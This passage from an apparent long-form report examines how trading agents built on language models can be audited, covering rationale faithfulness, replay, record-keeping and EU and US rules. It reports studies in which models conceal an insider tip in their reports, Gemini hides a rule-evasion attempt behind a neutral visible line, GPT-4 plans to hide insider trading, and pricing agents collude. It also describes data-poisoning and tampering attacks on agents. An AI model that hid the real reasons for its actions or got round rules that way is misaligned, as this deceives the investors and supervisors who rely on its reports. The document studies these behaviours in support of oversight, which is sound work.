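Shkolnikov did examine reports, by measuring how strongly Gemma and Qwen favoured an answer that hid the tip. In one version of the prompt, Amy already knew where the information had come from, and in another she didn't. When she didn't know, the preference for concealment was on average 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The wording of the question had a large effect. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively phrased questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively phrased ones.

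An agent's account of a trade can therefore depend on what its reader already knows. As an easy precaution, a fund could tell its agent that reviewers have everything the agent has read, although the largest models may respond differently from these two.

### Confidence and hidden reasoning in Alpha Arena

In the Alpha Arena contest, six models traded cryptocurrencies with real money and had to give a short justification, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and an exit plan. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published by the organiser, Nof1, reproduces one trade in detail. On 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin with a confidence of 0.72, borrowing to take a position 20 times the money it put up. Its justification cited strong short-term momentum and a longer-term recovery from "oversold" conditions, meaning the price had earlier fallen unusually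 far.

Anyone can check this justification against the data in the prompt. The figures it quotes are correct, but it omits two signs of a falling longer-term trend: the price was below its longer moving average, and a trend indicator was strongly negative. The word "oversold" is also doubtful, because traders usually apply it when an index of recent gains and losses falls below 30, and the lowest longer-term reading in the prompt was 35.8. The position reached its profit target the next day, but the justification was still incomplete.

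A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the trades with a score of 0.7 succeed. Nof1 reported on 27 October that Qwen usually stated the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and that confidence appeared "decoupled from actual trading performance". ForkLog reported that the contest ended a week later with Qwen first and GPT-5 last. If confidence were unrelated to results, the most confident of six models would finish first and the least confident last one time in 30. This is too little evidence to confirm or overturn Nof1's judgment.

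The comparison between models also doesn't show whether an agent's trades at 0.9 confidence do better than its trades at 0.6, which a fund using that agent needs to know. KalshiBench, a more direct test, asked models about events that took place after their training data ended. Ren and colleagues report that every model was overconfident and that extra reasoning made calibration worse. Poor calibration could be expensive, because a confidence score may determine how much an agent invests. Nof1, for instance, told its models to tie position size to their stated confidence.

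Before the contest, Nof1 also found that a model's visible reasoning could differ from its internal reasoning. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash could hold its positions at most three times in a row and had to write one visible line of reasoning with each action. Its longer internal reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then issued a command to update its trading plan, gave a neutral reason in the visible line, and went back to holding. A reviewer who read only the visible line would have seen a routine change of plan, not an attempt to get around a rule.

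### How often models disclose what influenced them

Outside trading, researchers have measured omissions more directly. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The team gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

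*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested newer models on a different kind of decision. The researchers changed one fact in a scenario, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the new rationale mentioned that fact. Rationales nearly always mentioned some changes, such as the removal of a cost (97% to 100%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an increase in probability in at least 92% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. In other cases, a factor changed the decision but didn't appear in the rationale. The higher disclosure rates don't show that models have become more candid since 2025, because a change in cost is a more respectable reason to give than a hint about the answer.

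For Norvik, this means a rationale may mention the news even though the agent would have bought without it. An investor who blamed the news service for the loss would then be mistaken.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, looked for the same mismatch in finance. They had four small open-weight models predict which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which borrowers would repay loans, and which Hong Kong finance workers' licences would lapse. They also asked each model whether each input, such as a company's debt ratio, would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. They compared the answers with the direction of each input's effect according to SHAP, the attribution method based on game theory.

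The models' average agreement ranged from 25% to 50%, and from 29% to 57% when the prompt also asked for a short explanation. Guessing would produce agreement one time in three. In one case, Qwen's answer listed a positive effect for its most important input for predicting bankruptcy, but that input's effect on its predictions was strongly negative. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models' answers reflected the ordinary associations of words like "profit" and "liabilities".

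The study gives only limited evidence about rationales for trades. Its questions were about inputs in general, not why a model had reached a particular decision, so a model could have taken them to be about companies rather than its own predictions. The models were also small and predicted poorly, and SHAP has its own weaknesses. But the suspected cause would affect trading agents too, since "good news" sounds like a reason to buy whether or not it affected the decision.

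### Running the agent again without the news

A counterfactual is also the most direct test of a rationale. If the agent gives momentum as its only reason for buying Norvik, the firm can restore Monday's prompt, remove the news and run the agent again. If the agent no longer buys, the news mattered and the rationale omitted it.

A single rerun can mislead, however, because of the random draw. Take the agent from earlier that buys in 70 of 100 runs with the news and in 20 of 100 without it. One rerun without the news would still produce a purchase 20% of the time, and the firm would wrongly clear the rationale. If the news had no effect, and the agent bought 70% of the time either way, one rerun would produce no purchase 30% of the time, and the firm would wrongly reject the rationale. With 100 runs of each kind, the gap of 50 percentage points is about eight times its standard error, which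 is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 6 percentage points

Even then, the answer about Monday's trade is a probability. If good news never stops the agent from buying, about 50 of the 70 purchases depended on the news and the other 20 would have happened anyway. The chance that Monday's purchase depended on the news is therefore 50/70, or about 71%. Giving this figure is more accurate than saying the news did or didn't cause the trade.

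Different changes test different things.

| What the firm changes | What it learns if the result changes |
|---|---|
| Removes Norvik's news | The purchase depended on there being news |
| Substitutes another company's news | The purchase depended on what the news said |
| Keeps the news but rewrites the rationale before the model gives its order | The order depended on the written reasoning |
| Tells the agent that the reader already has the news | The agent's report depends on what its reader knows |

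Wang applied the first two changes to whole trading runs. In the original runs, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, and every model that traded actively tended to buy shares with favourable news. Yet those decisions were no better than the ones agents made with no news, or with news about the wrong company. The rationales may have been faithful on this point, since the agents apparently did buy on the news, but the news didn't help them choose shares. A test of faithfulness can't reveal this, because it checks only whether the stated reason explains the trade, not whether it justifies it.

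Intervention tests are better at showing that a rationale is incomplete than at showing that it is complete, because the firm can test only the influences it thinks of. Few reviewers would have thought to change the name of Llama's employer. The firm also needs access to the same version of the model, which the vendor may have replaced by the time anyone asks.

### Reading the model's internal activity

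Some researchers examine the numbers a model computes while writing instead of the text it writes, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's activity at some point into a short list of active features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so they might label one that responds to upbeat company reports "good news". They can then strengthen or suppress the feature and see how the output changes. If the "good news" feature was active when the agent bought Norvik, and suppressing it stops the purchase, a rationale that mentions only momentum is incomplete.

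*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to economic forecasts. It linked the model's activity to concepts such as sentiment and technical analysis and estimated how much each contributed to the forecasts. The researchers could also steer the model to be more or less risk-averse. Steering a feature is stronger evidence than labelling it, because steering shows the feature can change the output. But Ren and colleagues list the work among studies that keep no record of individual decisions, so it is better evidence about a model's general tendencies than about why it made a particular trade.

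Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater of Barclays tried similar tools on trading examples in *Beyond the Black Box: Interpretability of LLMs in Finance* (2025). They argue that a lack of transparency is a serious problem in an industry as heavily regulated as finance. By October 2026, in a podcast by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, they were presenting their approach as a way to monitor AI.

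These methods have two main weaknesses. First, the labels are people's interpretations, and a feature that responds to good news in the examples someone checked may also respond to other things. Second, unusual activity is hard to judge. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rival changed how market data appeared to a pricing agent without changing any numbers. Researchers could tell from the agent's internal activity that someone had interfered, but not which of its prices were harmful.

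The greater obstacle is access, because reading or steering a model's internal activity requires its weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine what it does. Vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers the weights of their leading models. Some simpler tests need only the probabilities of the possible next tokens, but vendors may restrict those too. A fund that wants to examine its agent's internal activity must either rely on the vendor to do the work or use an open-weight model, even if it thinks a closed model trades better.

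### What rationales are good for

Rationales have practical advantages over these methods. They take almost no extra computation, because the model can write one in the same call that produces the order, whereas AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 calls to calculate SHAP values for a single loan application. Rationales also contain claims that a reviewer can check. Checking Claude's bitcoin justification takes a few minutes and no special software, and it shows which figures are accurate and which are missing.

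Some evidence also links stated plans to later behaviour. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents traded in simulated markets and wrote down their plans. Agents whose plans favoured buying also forecast higher prices and were significantly more likely to be net buyers in the next period. *Dissecting AI Trading* concludes that the reasoning drives the agents' beliefs, but a correlation can't establish that, since the same market data could have produced both the plan and the order. The correlation may still be enough for a supervisor who wants advance warning of what an agent will do.

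Reasoning text sometimes exposes misconduct that the trades would not. An insider trade can look like an ordinary purchase in the order log, but GPT-4's private reasoning recorded the tip and the plan to hide it. Baker and colleagues found that a model used as a monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. In a study of pricing agents that Ren and colleagues describe, the model that colluded most openly stated its intent to cooperate. But the model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price, so a reviewer can't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that an agent behaved properly. A firm that wants to keep this evidence useful should not train its agent to make its reasoning look good.

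A rationale is more useful when it commits the agent to a plan. Claude's exit plan for bitcoin included a profit target, a price at which to cut the loss, and a condition that would invalidate the trade. A reviewer can check whether the agent followed such a plan without knowing why the agent wrote it, and a separate program can enforce parts of it. Nof1 found that requiring a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan also improved the agents' performance.

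A rationale can help to justify a trade that it doesn't fully explain. If it describes Norvik's momentum correctly, and the fund has good evidence for buying on momentum, a reviewer may reasonably conclude that the purchase was sound even though the news tipped the decision. But the reviewer would be wrong to expect the agent to buy the next share with strong momentum and no news, because it bought only one time in five in the reruns without news.

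## Reconstructing a decision from records

An auditor who can't rely on the agent's rationale can still reconstruct Monday's decision from other evidence, such as the data the agent received, the model version it ran on, its order and the broker's confirmation. The firm has to save this evidence at the time of the trade and keep it where the agent can't change it. Ren and colleagues build their survey of language-model trading agents around this approach.

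### Ranking the evidence

Auditors trust a bank's letter about a company's balance more than the company's own figure. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents on the same principle.

| Evidence, weakest first | For the Norvik trade | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The rationale and stated confidence | It may leave out what drove the purchase |
| Internal records | The firm's logs of data, memory and orders | The logging program may have missed something |
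| Re-performance and stress tests | Running Monday's decision again, with and without the news | The model may have changed since Monday |
| Model inspection | The features active inside the model | People chose the labels for those features |
| External confirmation | The broker's statement | It covers only what happened outside the agent |

A piece of evidence is ranked by where it came from, how well it supports the claim, and whether anyone could have altered it. If the agent can rewrite a log, the log counts as the agent's own account, however detailed it is. Ren and colleagues want every stage of a trade to have at least one source of evidence that the agent doesn't control.

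The ranking measures independence better than relevance. A broker's statement is excellent evidence that the fund bought 10,000 shares but does not show why. Ranking model inspection above re-performance is also debatable, since rerunning the agent without the news directly tests what it does.

### The five-part test

Ren and colleagues propose a simple test: can a reviewer rebuild a single decision from the records alone? When they applied it to published studies, they looked for five elements:

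- the inputs, with the time each became available;
- the agent's stated reasoning;
- a link from the order to the intention or authorization behind it;
- the model version and its settings;
- any human approval or override.

None of the reviewed studies keeps all five kinds of record: the inputs, the reasoning, the links to orders, the approvals and the version of the firm's policy. The closest keep three. Alpha Arena, a cryptocurrency trading contest, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the links to orders. A design called Authority-Inference Separation kept the links to orders, the approvals and the policy version. Its agent can only propose a trade. A separate program checks the mandate and approvals, then issues a one-time permission for that exact trade. In the designers' tests, the system accepted all 8 valid actions and none of the 36 unauthorized ones. An agent that had the rules only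 in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36.

The count is provisional because one person judged what each study recorded, often from a summary. It also covers only published research, and a bank may keep fuller, unpublished records. Still, the gap means nobody has publicly shown a complete reconstruction of a language-model agent's trade.

### A record of the Norvik trade

Suppose the language-model agent from the previous section bought Norvik and gave momentum as its only reason. This time the news was about Norvik, and the firm kept a full record. The auditor added the last two rows after Friday's loss.

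| Field | What the record contains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Three weeks of prices, and a story headed "Norvik wins its largest order", which arrived at 8:02 on Monday with Monday's date | Internal record |
| Data checks | A comparison of prices with a second source; no check on the dates of news | Internal record |
| Memory | The note "Norvik's outlook is good", which the agent wrote at 8:03 and read at 9:31 | Internal record |
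| Model and settings | The model's name and version, the full prompt and the randomness setting | Internal record, partly on the vendor's word |
| Rationale | "The price has risen for three weeks and the trend is strong"; confidence 0.8 | The agent's own account |
| Intention and authority | Buy up to $500,000 of Norvik; position limit checked at 9:31 | Internal record |
| Human involvement | None on Monday; a manager had approved the limit a month before | Internal record |
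| Fill | 10,000 shares at $50 | Broker's confirmation |
| Source of the story | The same text in the publisher's archive, dated March 2024 | External confirmation |
| Replay | Purchases in 70 of 100 runs with the story and 20 of 100 without it | Re-performance |

An auditor following the rationale would have checked the price data, which were correct. The fault was in an input that the rationale didn't mention. The "good news" was more than two years old, and other investors had long since acted on it.

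There is about a 71% chance that the purchase depended on the story, as calculated in the previous section, so the loss most likely came from wrong data. Norvik's fall may have been bad luck, but the agent would probably not have owned the shares if the story had carried the correct date.

In September 2008, a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online, and people took it for a new filing. The share price fell by as much as 76% within minutes, according to *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009). The Register (2008) reported that the archived story had no date, so Google gave it the current one. A reporter at a research firm then found it in a search, and the headline reached Bloomberg screens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008), United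 blamed a newspaper's website for posting the article with a changed date, while the newspaper's owner pointed to Google's software. Settling such a dispute takes time-stamped records from each company that handled the story.

### Tracing the story to other trades

After finding the source of a loss, the reviewer has to look for everything else that source affected. The false date affected more than Monday's purchase.

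| Day | Decision | Connection with the story |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Bought 4,000 shares in Halden, a supplier of Norvik | The agent read its note about Norvik |
| Wednesday | Bought $200,000 of government bonds | It did not read the note, but Norvik had used up $500,000 of its cash |
| Thursday | Kept Norvik when the price slipped to $48 | The agent read the note again |

Thursday's decision produced no order, so a reviewer with only an order log would miss it. Firms therefore also need to record decisions to do nothing. The bond purchase was sound in itself, although the agent might have bought more bonds if it had not bought Norvik.

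An agent can read a note without relying on it. In an experiment described by Ren and colleagues, 69% of fake news items reached an agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. The auditor should therefore rerun Tuesday's decision without the note before concluding that the story caused the Halden purchase.

The Halden purchase might also have made money, and then nobody would have had an obvious reason to look at it. The survey describes a test of attacks on trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A firm that investigates only losses will miss many decisions that rest on bad data.

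Correcting the news feed isn't enough either, because the note is still in the agent's memory. In another experiment, TradeTrap, false memories persisted between sessions. Tampering with an agent's state led to a 61% loss that its risk controls failed to prevent. Yet Ren and colleagues found no agent design that records which later decisions relied on which belief. They suggest that researchers plant known faults and measure how many affected decisions a reviewer finds and how many unaffected ones they wrongly flag.

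### Replay and its limits

Replay means running the agent again on the same inputs to see whether it makes the same decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports more than 4,700 runs of seven models on three tasks: handling suspicious payments, checking proposed trades against a portfolio's limits, and resolving data errors. Each task had 50 cases. The models' randomness setting was meant to be zero. The frontier models, from Anthropic and Google, made the same decision in every run on 50% to 96% of the cases, depending on the model and task.

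A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, made the same decision every time on 94% to 100% of the cases but was right on only 20% to 42%. It was consistent partly because it gave most cases the same answer. For example, it answered "modify" for 82% of the proposed trades. GPT-OSS 20B, another small model, was less consistent and made the same decision every time on only 62% to 86% of cases.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, later removed the task about proposed trades because its totals and labels were inconsistent, which narrows the frontier models' range to 64–94%. The accuracy figures are less reliable than the repetition figures because no independent expert had checked the answers counted as correct.

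*DFAH-Bench* also tested newer models on the two remaining tasks, with three runs per case. On average, 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's agreed with the most common decision for the case. But only 52% and 45% followed the most common path, meaning the same tool calls, including searches, in the same order and with the same details. With three runs, the lowest possible figure is 33%. Some differences were only in wording, but others changed what evidence the model found. In one case, Claude searched for past data errors in each of its three runs and always decided to refer the problem to a person. Two of the searches found a record of 50 similar cases, but the third used a slightly different term and found nothing.

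One reason that replays fail is the random draw that usually picks each word. Setting the randomness to zero should remove it, but identical requests to a hosted model can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

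so the order of additions affects the result. A vendor's server processes many customers' requests together, and the number in each batch can change the order of the additions. If "buy" and "hold" have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse the decision. A firm that runs its own model can prevent this with software whose results don't depend on the size of the batch.

A single failed replay therefore shows very little, because the Norvik agent would fail to repeat its purchase 30% of the time even if nothing had changed. It doesn't show that the purchase was wrong or that someone falsified the record. A hundred replays show much more. If none produced a purchase, the true rate of purchases in replay would probably be below 3%. In that case, either Monday's purchase was a rare accident, the model had changed, or the record lacked something the agent had seen.

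Even a high rate of repetition may not be enough for an audit. If each decision has a 95% chance of repeating, a supervisor who replays 20 decisions once each has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing them all repeat.

A successful replay can also hide gaps in the record. In one test for *DFAH-Bench*, two small models completed 48 runs with perfect agreement between repeats. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call, or all the tool calls, from every record, and the agreement remained perfect because every repeat was missing the same information. Comparing the records with a separate log from the program that ran the tools exposed every deletion. Firms therefore need a second record of what the agent did, preferably from a system that doesn't share the first one's faults.

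### Checking reports against accounts

Records can also show whether an agent reports its own trades correctly. The main part of *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,299 rounds of cryptocurrency trading from 30 September to 7 October. Ten models each traded at real market prices, starting with $10,000 of pretend money. After each round's decision, the model received a receipt and the state of its account. It then had to report its cash, total value, holdings and number of completed orders in a fixed format, and a program compared the report with the receipt.

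Overall, 97.35% of the decisions were valid and 90.81% of the reports were accurate. DeepSeek V3.2 produced valid decisions for 98.73% of requests but accurate reports for only 14.33%. Excluding DeepSeek, about 98% of the reports were accurate. An agent can therefore issue usable orders reliably and still be a very poor source of information about its account.

Most of the errors were less sinister than a reader might infer from the DeepSeek figure. Of the 668 inaccurate reports from all ten models, 397 were unreadable, cut off or empty, and 271 were readable but broke the format or contained wrong figures. One DeepSeek report gave the correct cash and holdings and said in its summary that no orders had gone through, but gave the number of completed orders as two, and another gave it as 1,584,655,368.

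A decision counted as valid if it followed the required format, even if it was to do nothing. Only 3% of valid decisions contained an order, so most reports described rounds in which the agent had not tried to trade. The models could also commit to keeping a minimum share in cash or limiting their largest holding. They met 97.56% of these commitments when they proposed no order, but only 62.63% when they proposed one. Some of the unmet commitments came from orders that the system had rejected.

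The cash and holdings in the accounts matched the recorded trades in every round, including those with inaccurate reports. For facts such as how many Norvik shares it owns, a firm should therefore check its accounts and the broker's statement rather than ask the agent. The match shows only that the arithmetic was right, because the researchers' own program simulated the trades and no outside broker confirmed them.

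*FIDES-Live* did not test whether the models' rationales matched their orders, whether their reasoning was honest or whether they could trade well. In the one week with final results, seven of the ten models had perfect reports and all ten lost money.

### Teams of agents

Many trading agents are teams of agents, which makes responsibility harder to trace. Suppose an analyst agent read the old story and told a trader agent, "Norvik's outlook is good". The trader never saw the story or its date. A transcript of their discussion would show that the trader had relied on the analyst, but not that the analyst had relied on a false date. To show that, the record has to link the trader's order to the analyst's message, and the message to the story.

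Finding the source of a failure is hard even with a transcript. Ren and colleagues cite Who&When, a benchmark of automated methods for diagnosing failures by teams of agents outside finance. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. An auditor can learn more than the transcript shows by removing the analyst's message, rerunning the trader and checking whether it still buys.

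A risk-manager agent on the team is not an independent check if the same fault can affect it. In one attack in the survey, researchers tampered with the risk manager and reversed its decision on at least 95.5% of the days when an attack was possible.

### Model updates and storage

The model's version is among the hardest things to record reliably, because customers usually can't check which model answered a request. Tian and colleagues therefore attribute their results to the model names they requested, not necessarily to particular models.

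Khatchadourian's work shows how easily a log can be wrong. The tables in *Replayable Financial Agents* name Claude Opus 4.5, but *DFAH-Bench* explains that the recorded identifier belonged to the earlier Claude Opus 4. The logs also recorded the Claude models' randomness setting as zero, but the requests had omitted it, so the models used the vendor's default. A firm should save the exact request it sent and the exact reply, not just a summary of its intended settings. It can also rerun a fixed set of old decisions every day, since a sudden change in the results is a sign that the model has changed.

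A firm that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy to replay decisions later. A copy of a model with a trillion weights might take up a terabyte, at one byte per weight.

Storing the text costs much less. In *FIDES-Live*, ten models trading cryptocurrency over eight days used about 211 million tokens, which is less than a gigabyte at roughly four bytes a token. A firm making a million similar decisions a day would produce about 30 terabytes a year, which a large firm can easily afford to store. Replay can cost far more, since testing the Norvik purchase with and without the story took 200 runs of the model. Firms can limit the expense by saving every record but replaying only disputed trades and a random sample of the others.

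The firm also has to protect the records, which may reveal its strategy, and decide how long to keep them, subject to any legal minimum. To show that nobody has edited a file, the firm can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and send it to an outside party on the day of the trade. If the file still produces the same hash later, it hasn't changed since that day, but it may have been incorrect from the start.

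### Whether an AI can do the auditing

People can't read every decision of an agent that trades all day. Ren and colleagues propose an AI auditor that would read the records and draft findings. Ordinary software would do the replays and compare the agent's holdings with the broker's statement. The auditor could not change the records, would use a different family of models from the trading agent, and would have to cite a record for every finding. A person would then check the cited records and approve the findings.

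This division of work is sensible, but nobody has tested the whole design. In the Norvik case, an ordinary program could have compared the story's date with the publisher's archive. Without an archive, a language model might have helped by detecting that the text mentioned events from 2024.

Existing tests give reasons for caution. Ren and colleagues describe one in which language models had to detect misconduct by trading agents whose names gave away their roles. Without those names, the models scored 8 to 18 points lower, and a simple statistical detector did better than they did.

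In *DFAH-Bench*, two AI judges decided whether a banking assistant had enough evidence for a proposed action. Each judged 108 invented situations three times. One judge gave its most common verdict for a situation 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its verdicts followed the written rule. The other was less consistent, at 93.1%, but followed the rule in 82.6% of its verdicts. A firm that tested only for consistency would have chosen the judge that followed the rule less often.

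In a test about an expired offer, the more consistent judge wrongly approved 18 of 20 requests when it could read the assistant's rationale, but only 1 of 20 when it couldn't. This was a single selected task, and removing the rationale also shortened the text, so the cause is uncertain. As a precaution, a firm could have its AI auditor reach a preliminary finding before it reads the trading agent's rationale.

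### Does a record explain anything?

One could object that even a full record shows what happened but not why. The log for Norvik contains prices, a story and an order, but it doesn't show how the neural network got from the prices and the story to the order. The log would contain the same entries even if the agent had ignored the story.

This is true of the log by itself, but a record that allows replay can support causal claims. The Norvik replays show that the story made a purchase much more likely, even though they don't explain every calculation in the network. SHAP and the other attribution methods also need the original inputs and the same model, so a firm that keeps poor records can't produce those explanations either.

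Some causes of a decision lie outside the network. To learn why an old story carried Monday's date, the auditor has to examine the news supplier's records, because even a perfect account of the model's internal activity would not contain the answer.

The objection is stronger when the firm can no longer run the model. The record still shows that the agent received an old story, but the auditor can't test whether the story affected the decision. Replay also doesn't answer deeper questions, such as why the model responds so strongly to good news. Someone who wants to predict its behaviour in a different market may need to know that.

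The record also cannot show that buying on good news was a reasonable strategy, because that would take evidence from many other trades. It does show that the firm checked its prices against a second source but never checked the dates of its news. An investigator can ask the manager who approved the agent why the firm didn't check the dates.

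## What financial regulators require firms to explain

A supervisor investigating the Norvik trade could demand almost any record the firm had kept. But it depends mostly on the firm whether those records would show why the agent bought the shares, because financial law concentrates on how firms test, limit and supervise their trading systems. Supervisors can fine a firm that breaks binding rules. They also issue non-binding guidance on how they read the rules or what they regard as good practice, and most of what they have written about explaining AI is of this kind.

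### Which trading the EU's rules cover

MiFID II, a 2014 directive, is the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention, such as whether to place the order, when, at what price and for how many shares.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) interprets this definition broadly. If the agent chooses Norvik and the quantity, the firm is trading algorithmically even if a manager approves the order before it goes out, because the algorithm set the parameters. A model that only draws a trader's attention to Norvik falls outside the definition, provided no algorithm then executes the order.

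The duties fall on investment firms and members of exchanges, so a private investor who runs an agent does not have them. If that agent trades through a broker's direct connection to an exchange, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for compliance. When one company's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them, the executing firm is responsible too. The firm that answers to the supervisor may therefore know very little about why the agent placed the orders.

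### What RTS 6 requires

Article 17 of MiFID II lets national supervisors demand a description of a firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests, and request further information about its algorithmic trading at any time. These powers seem wide enough to cover a question about one purchase of Norvik, but the firm can only provide information it has kept or can reconstruct.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed duties and binds firms in every member state.

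| Question about the Norvik trade | What a firm must have under RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Which system placed the order? | A way to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, behind every order |
| Who allowed it to trade? | Authorization by someone whom senior management has designated, and limits set in advance on prices, order values and positions |
| Had anyone altered the software? | A record of each material change, showing when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it |
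| Does anyone understand the system? | Enough staff with technical knowledge of the algorithms and strategies, and compliance staff with at least a general understanding |
| Do the firm's logs match its broker's? | Comparison of its own logs with the records of brokers, exchanges and others |
| Why did the agent buy Norvik? | No specific requirement |

The firm must also validate its algorithms, strategies and controls every year. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies.

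The European Commission wrote these rules mainly to protect markets from disorder, and they do less to protect investors from poor choices. For example, an algorithm that only makes investment decisions is exempt from the testing rules if people execute its orders by hand. The rules also require surveillance software that can replay the sequence of orders a firm sent, which is different from rerunning the agent. The replay could expose a pattern like Coscia's decoys, but it would not show that the agent had read an old news story with the wrong date.

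EU law requires firms that use high-frequency techniques to record every order in a fixed format and keep the records for five years. The table for decisions to deal has 28 fields, including the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, the share, the price, the quantity and the exact time, but it has no field for the reason. The Norvik agent holds shares for days, so it probably doesn't count as high-frequency. If it did, a complete record of Monday's decision would include a code for the algorithm, "BUYI" and 10,000 shares at $50, but would not mention the story.

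### ESMA's call for explainable algorithms

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, so ESMA works from their existing provisions. ESMA concludes that trading algorithms "should be explainable" because firms must ensure that compliance staff have a general understanding of them. Firms must also be able to explain adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA wants national supervisors to check how firms account for AI in their annual validation, and *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, advises readers to expect these checks.

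The conclusion goes further than the rule it is based on. A compliance officer may know that the agent reads prices and news, favours rising shares with good reports, and can't invest more than $500,000 in one company. This general understanding of how the agent operates would not help the officer explain why it bought Norvik on Monday. ESMA doesn't specify whether firms must explain individual trades or only AI's general role, or how accurate an explanation has to be.

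ESMA calls the briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool", meaning it is intended to make national supervisors act more alike. Firms can depart from it without giving reasons. A supervisor who thinks an agent can't be explained would have to show a breach of RTS 6 itself, although inspectors may use the briefing to decide what to look for.

The briefing may have more practical effect on how firms handle changes to an agent. Firms must retest an agent after any material change, and ESMA suggests they consider retesting after, for example, retraining a machine-learning component or replacing a data feed. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The rule is harder to apply to language-model agents. When the agent wrote itself the note "Norvik's outlook is good", its later behaviour changed but its software didn't. ESMA's examples, which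 aren't meant to be complete, don't include changes to an agent's memory.

### The AI Act and data protection law

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and places strict duties on those it classes as high-risk, such as judging a person's creditworthiness or pricing their life or health insurance. According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list, which is open to annual review.

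The omission reflects the list's purpose, which is to cover uses that threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank that wrongly refuses someone a loan may keep them from buying a home. A bad purchase of Norvik costs an investor money, and a badly behaved agent could disrupt a market, but EU lawmakers deal with those harms mainly through financial regulation.

Adding trading to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses would give investors only a limited right to an explanation. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but only if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An investor who lost part of $30,000 in a risky fund would struggle to argue that the loss did such harm. For now, a firm whose agent deals directly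 with private clients has the lighter duty of making clear to them that they are dealing with AI.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It does not cover a fund's purchase of Norvik, because the agent used no personal data and decided nothing about a person.

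An agent that manages one client's account is a less certain case. It may use the client's income and attitude to risk, and each purchase commits the client's money. But the GDPR permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person or that the person has explicitly consented to, and one of these exceptions probably applies to someone who signs up for automated trading. The firm would still have to let the client contest a decision and have a human review it.

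Where the GDPR does apply, a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and a complicated formula is not enough. The EU's Court of Justice established this in February 2025, in the case of a customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which says how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. For a trading client, this explanation would have to concern the client's own data. The firm might say that the agent would have bought half as many Norvik shares for a more cautious client, but it would not have to mention the news story.

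### Brokers and banks in the United States

American law also starts with controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker that can send orders to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed set credit limits or look like mistakes. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC applied this rule to Knight Capital. A broker could comply fully even if nobody there knew why an agent placed an order to buy Norvik.

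The record-keeping rules assume that people make the trading decisions. A broker must keep a memorandum of each customer order for at least three years, showing the order's terms, its timing and who entered or accepted it. An investment adviser must keep a memorandum of each order for five years, naming the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. In a fully autonomous fund, no person does either, though the fund could name the manager who approved the agent. That would give the SEC someone to question but would not explain why the agent made the trade.

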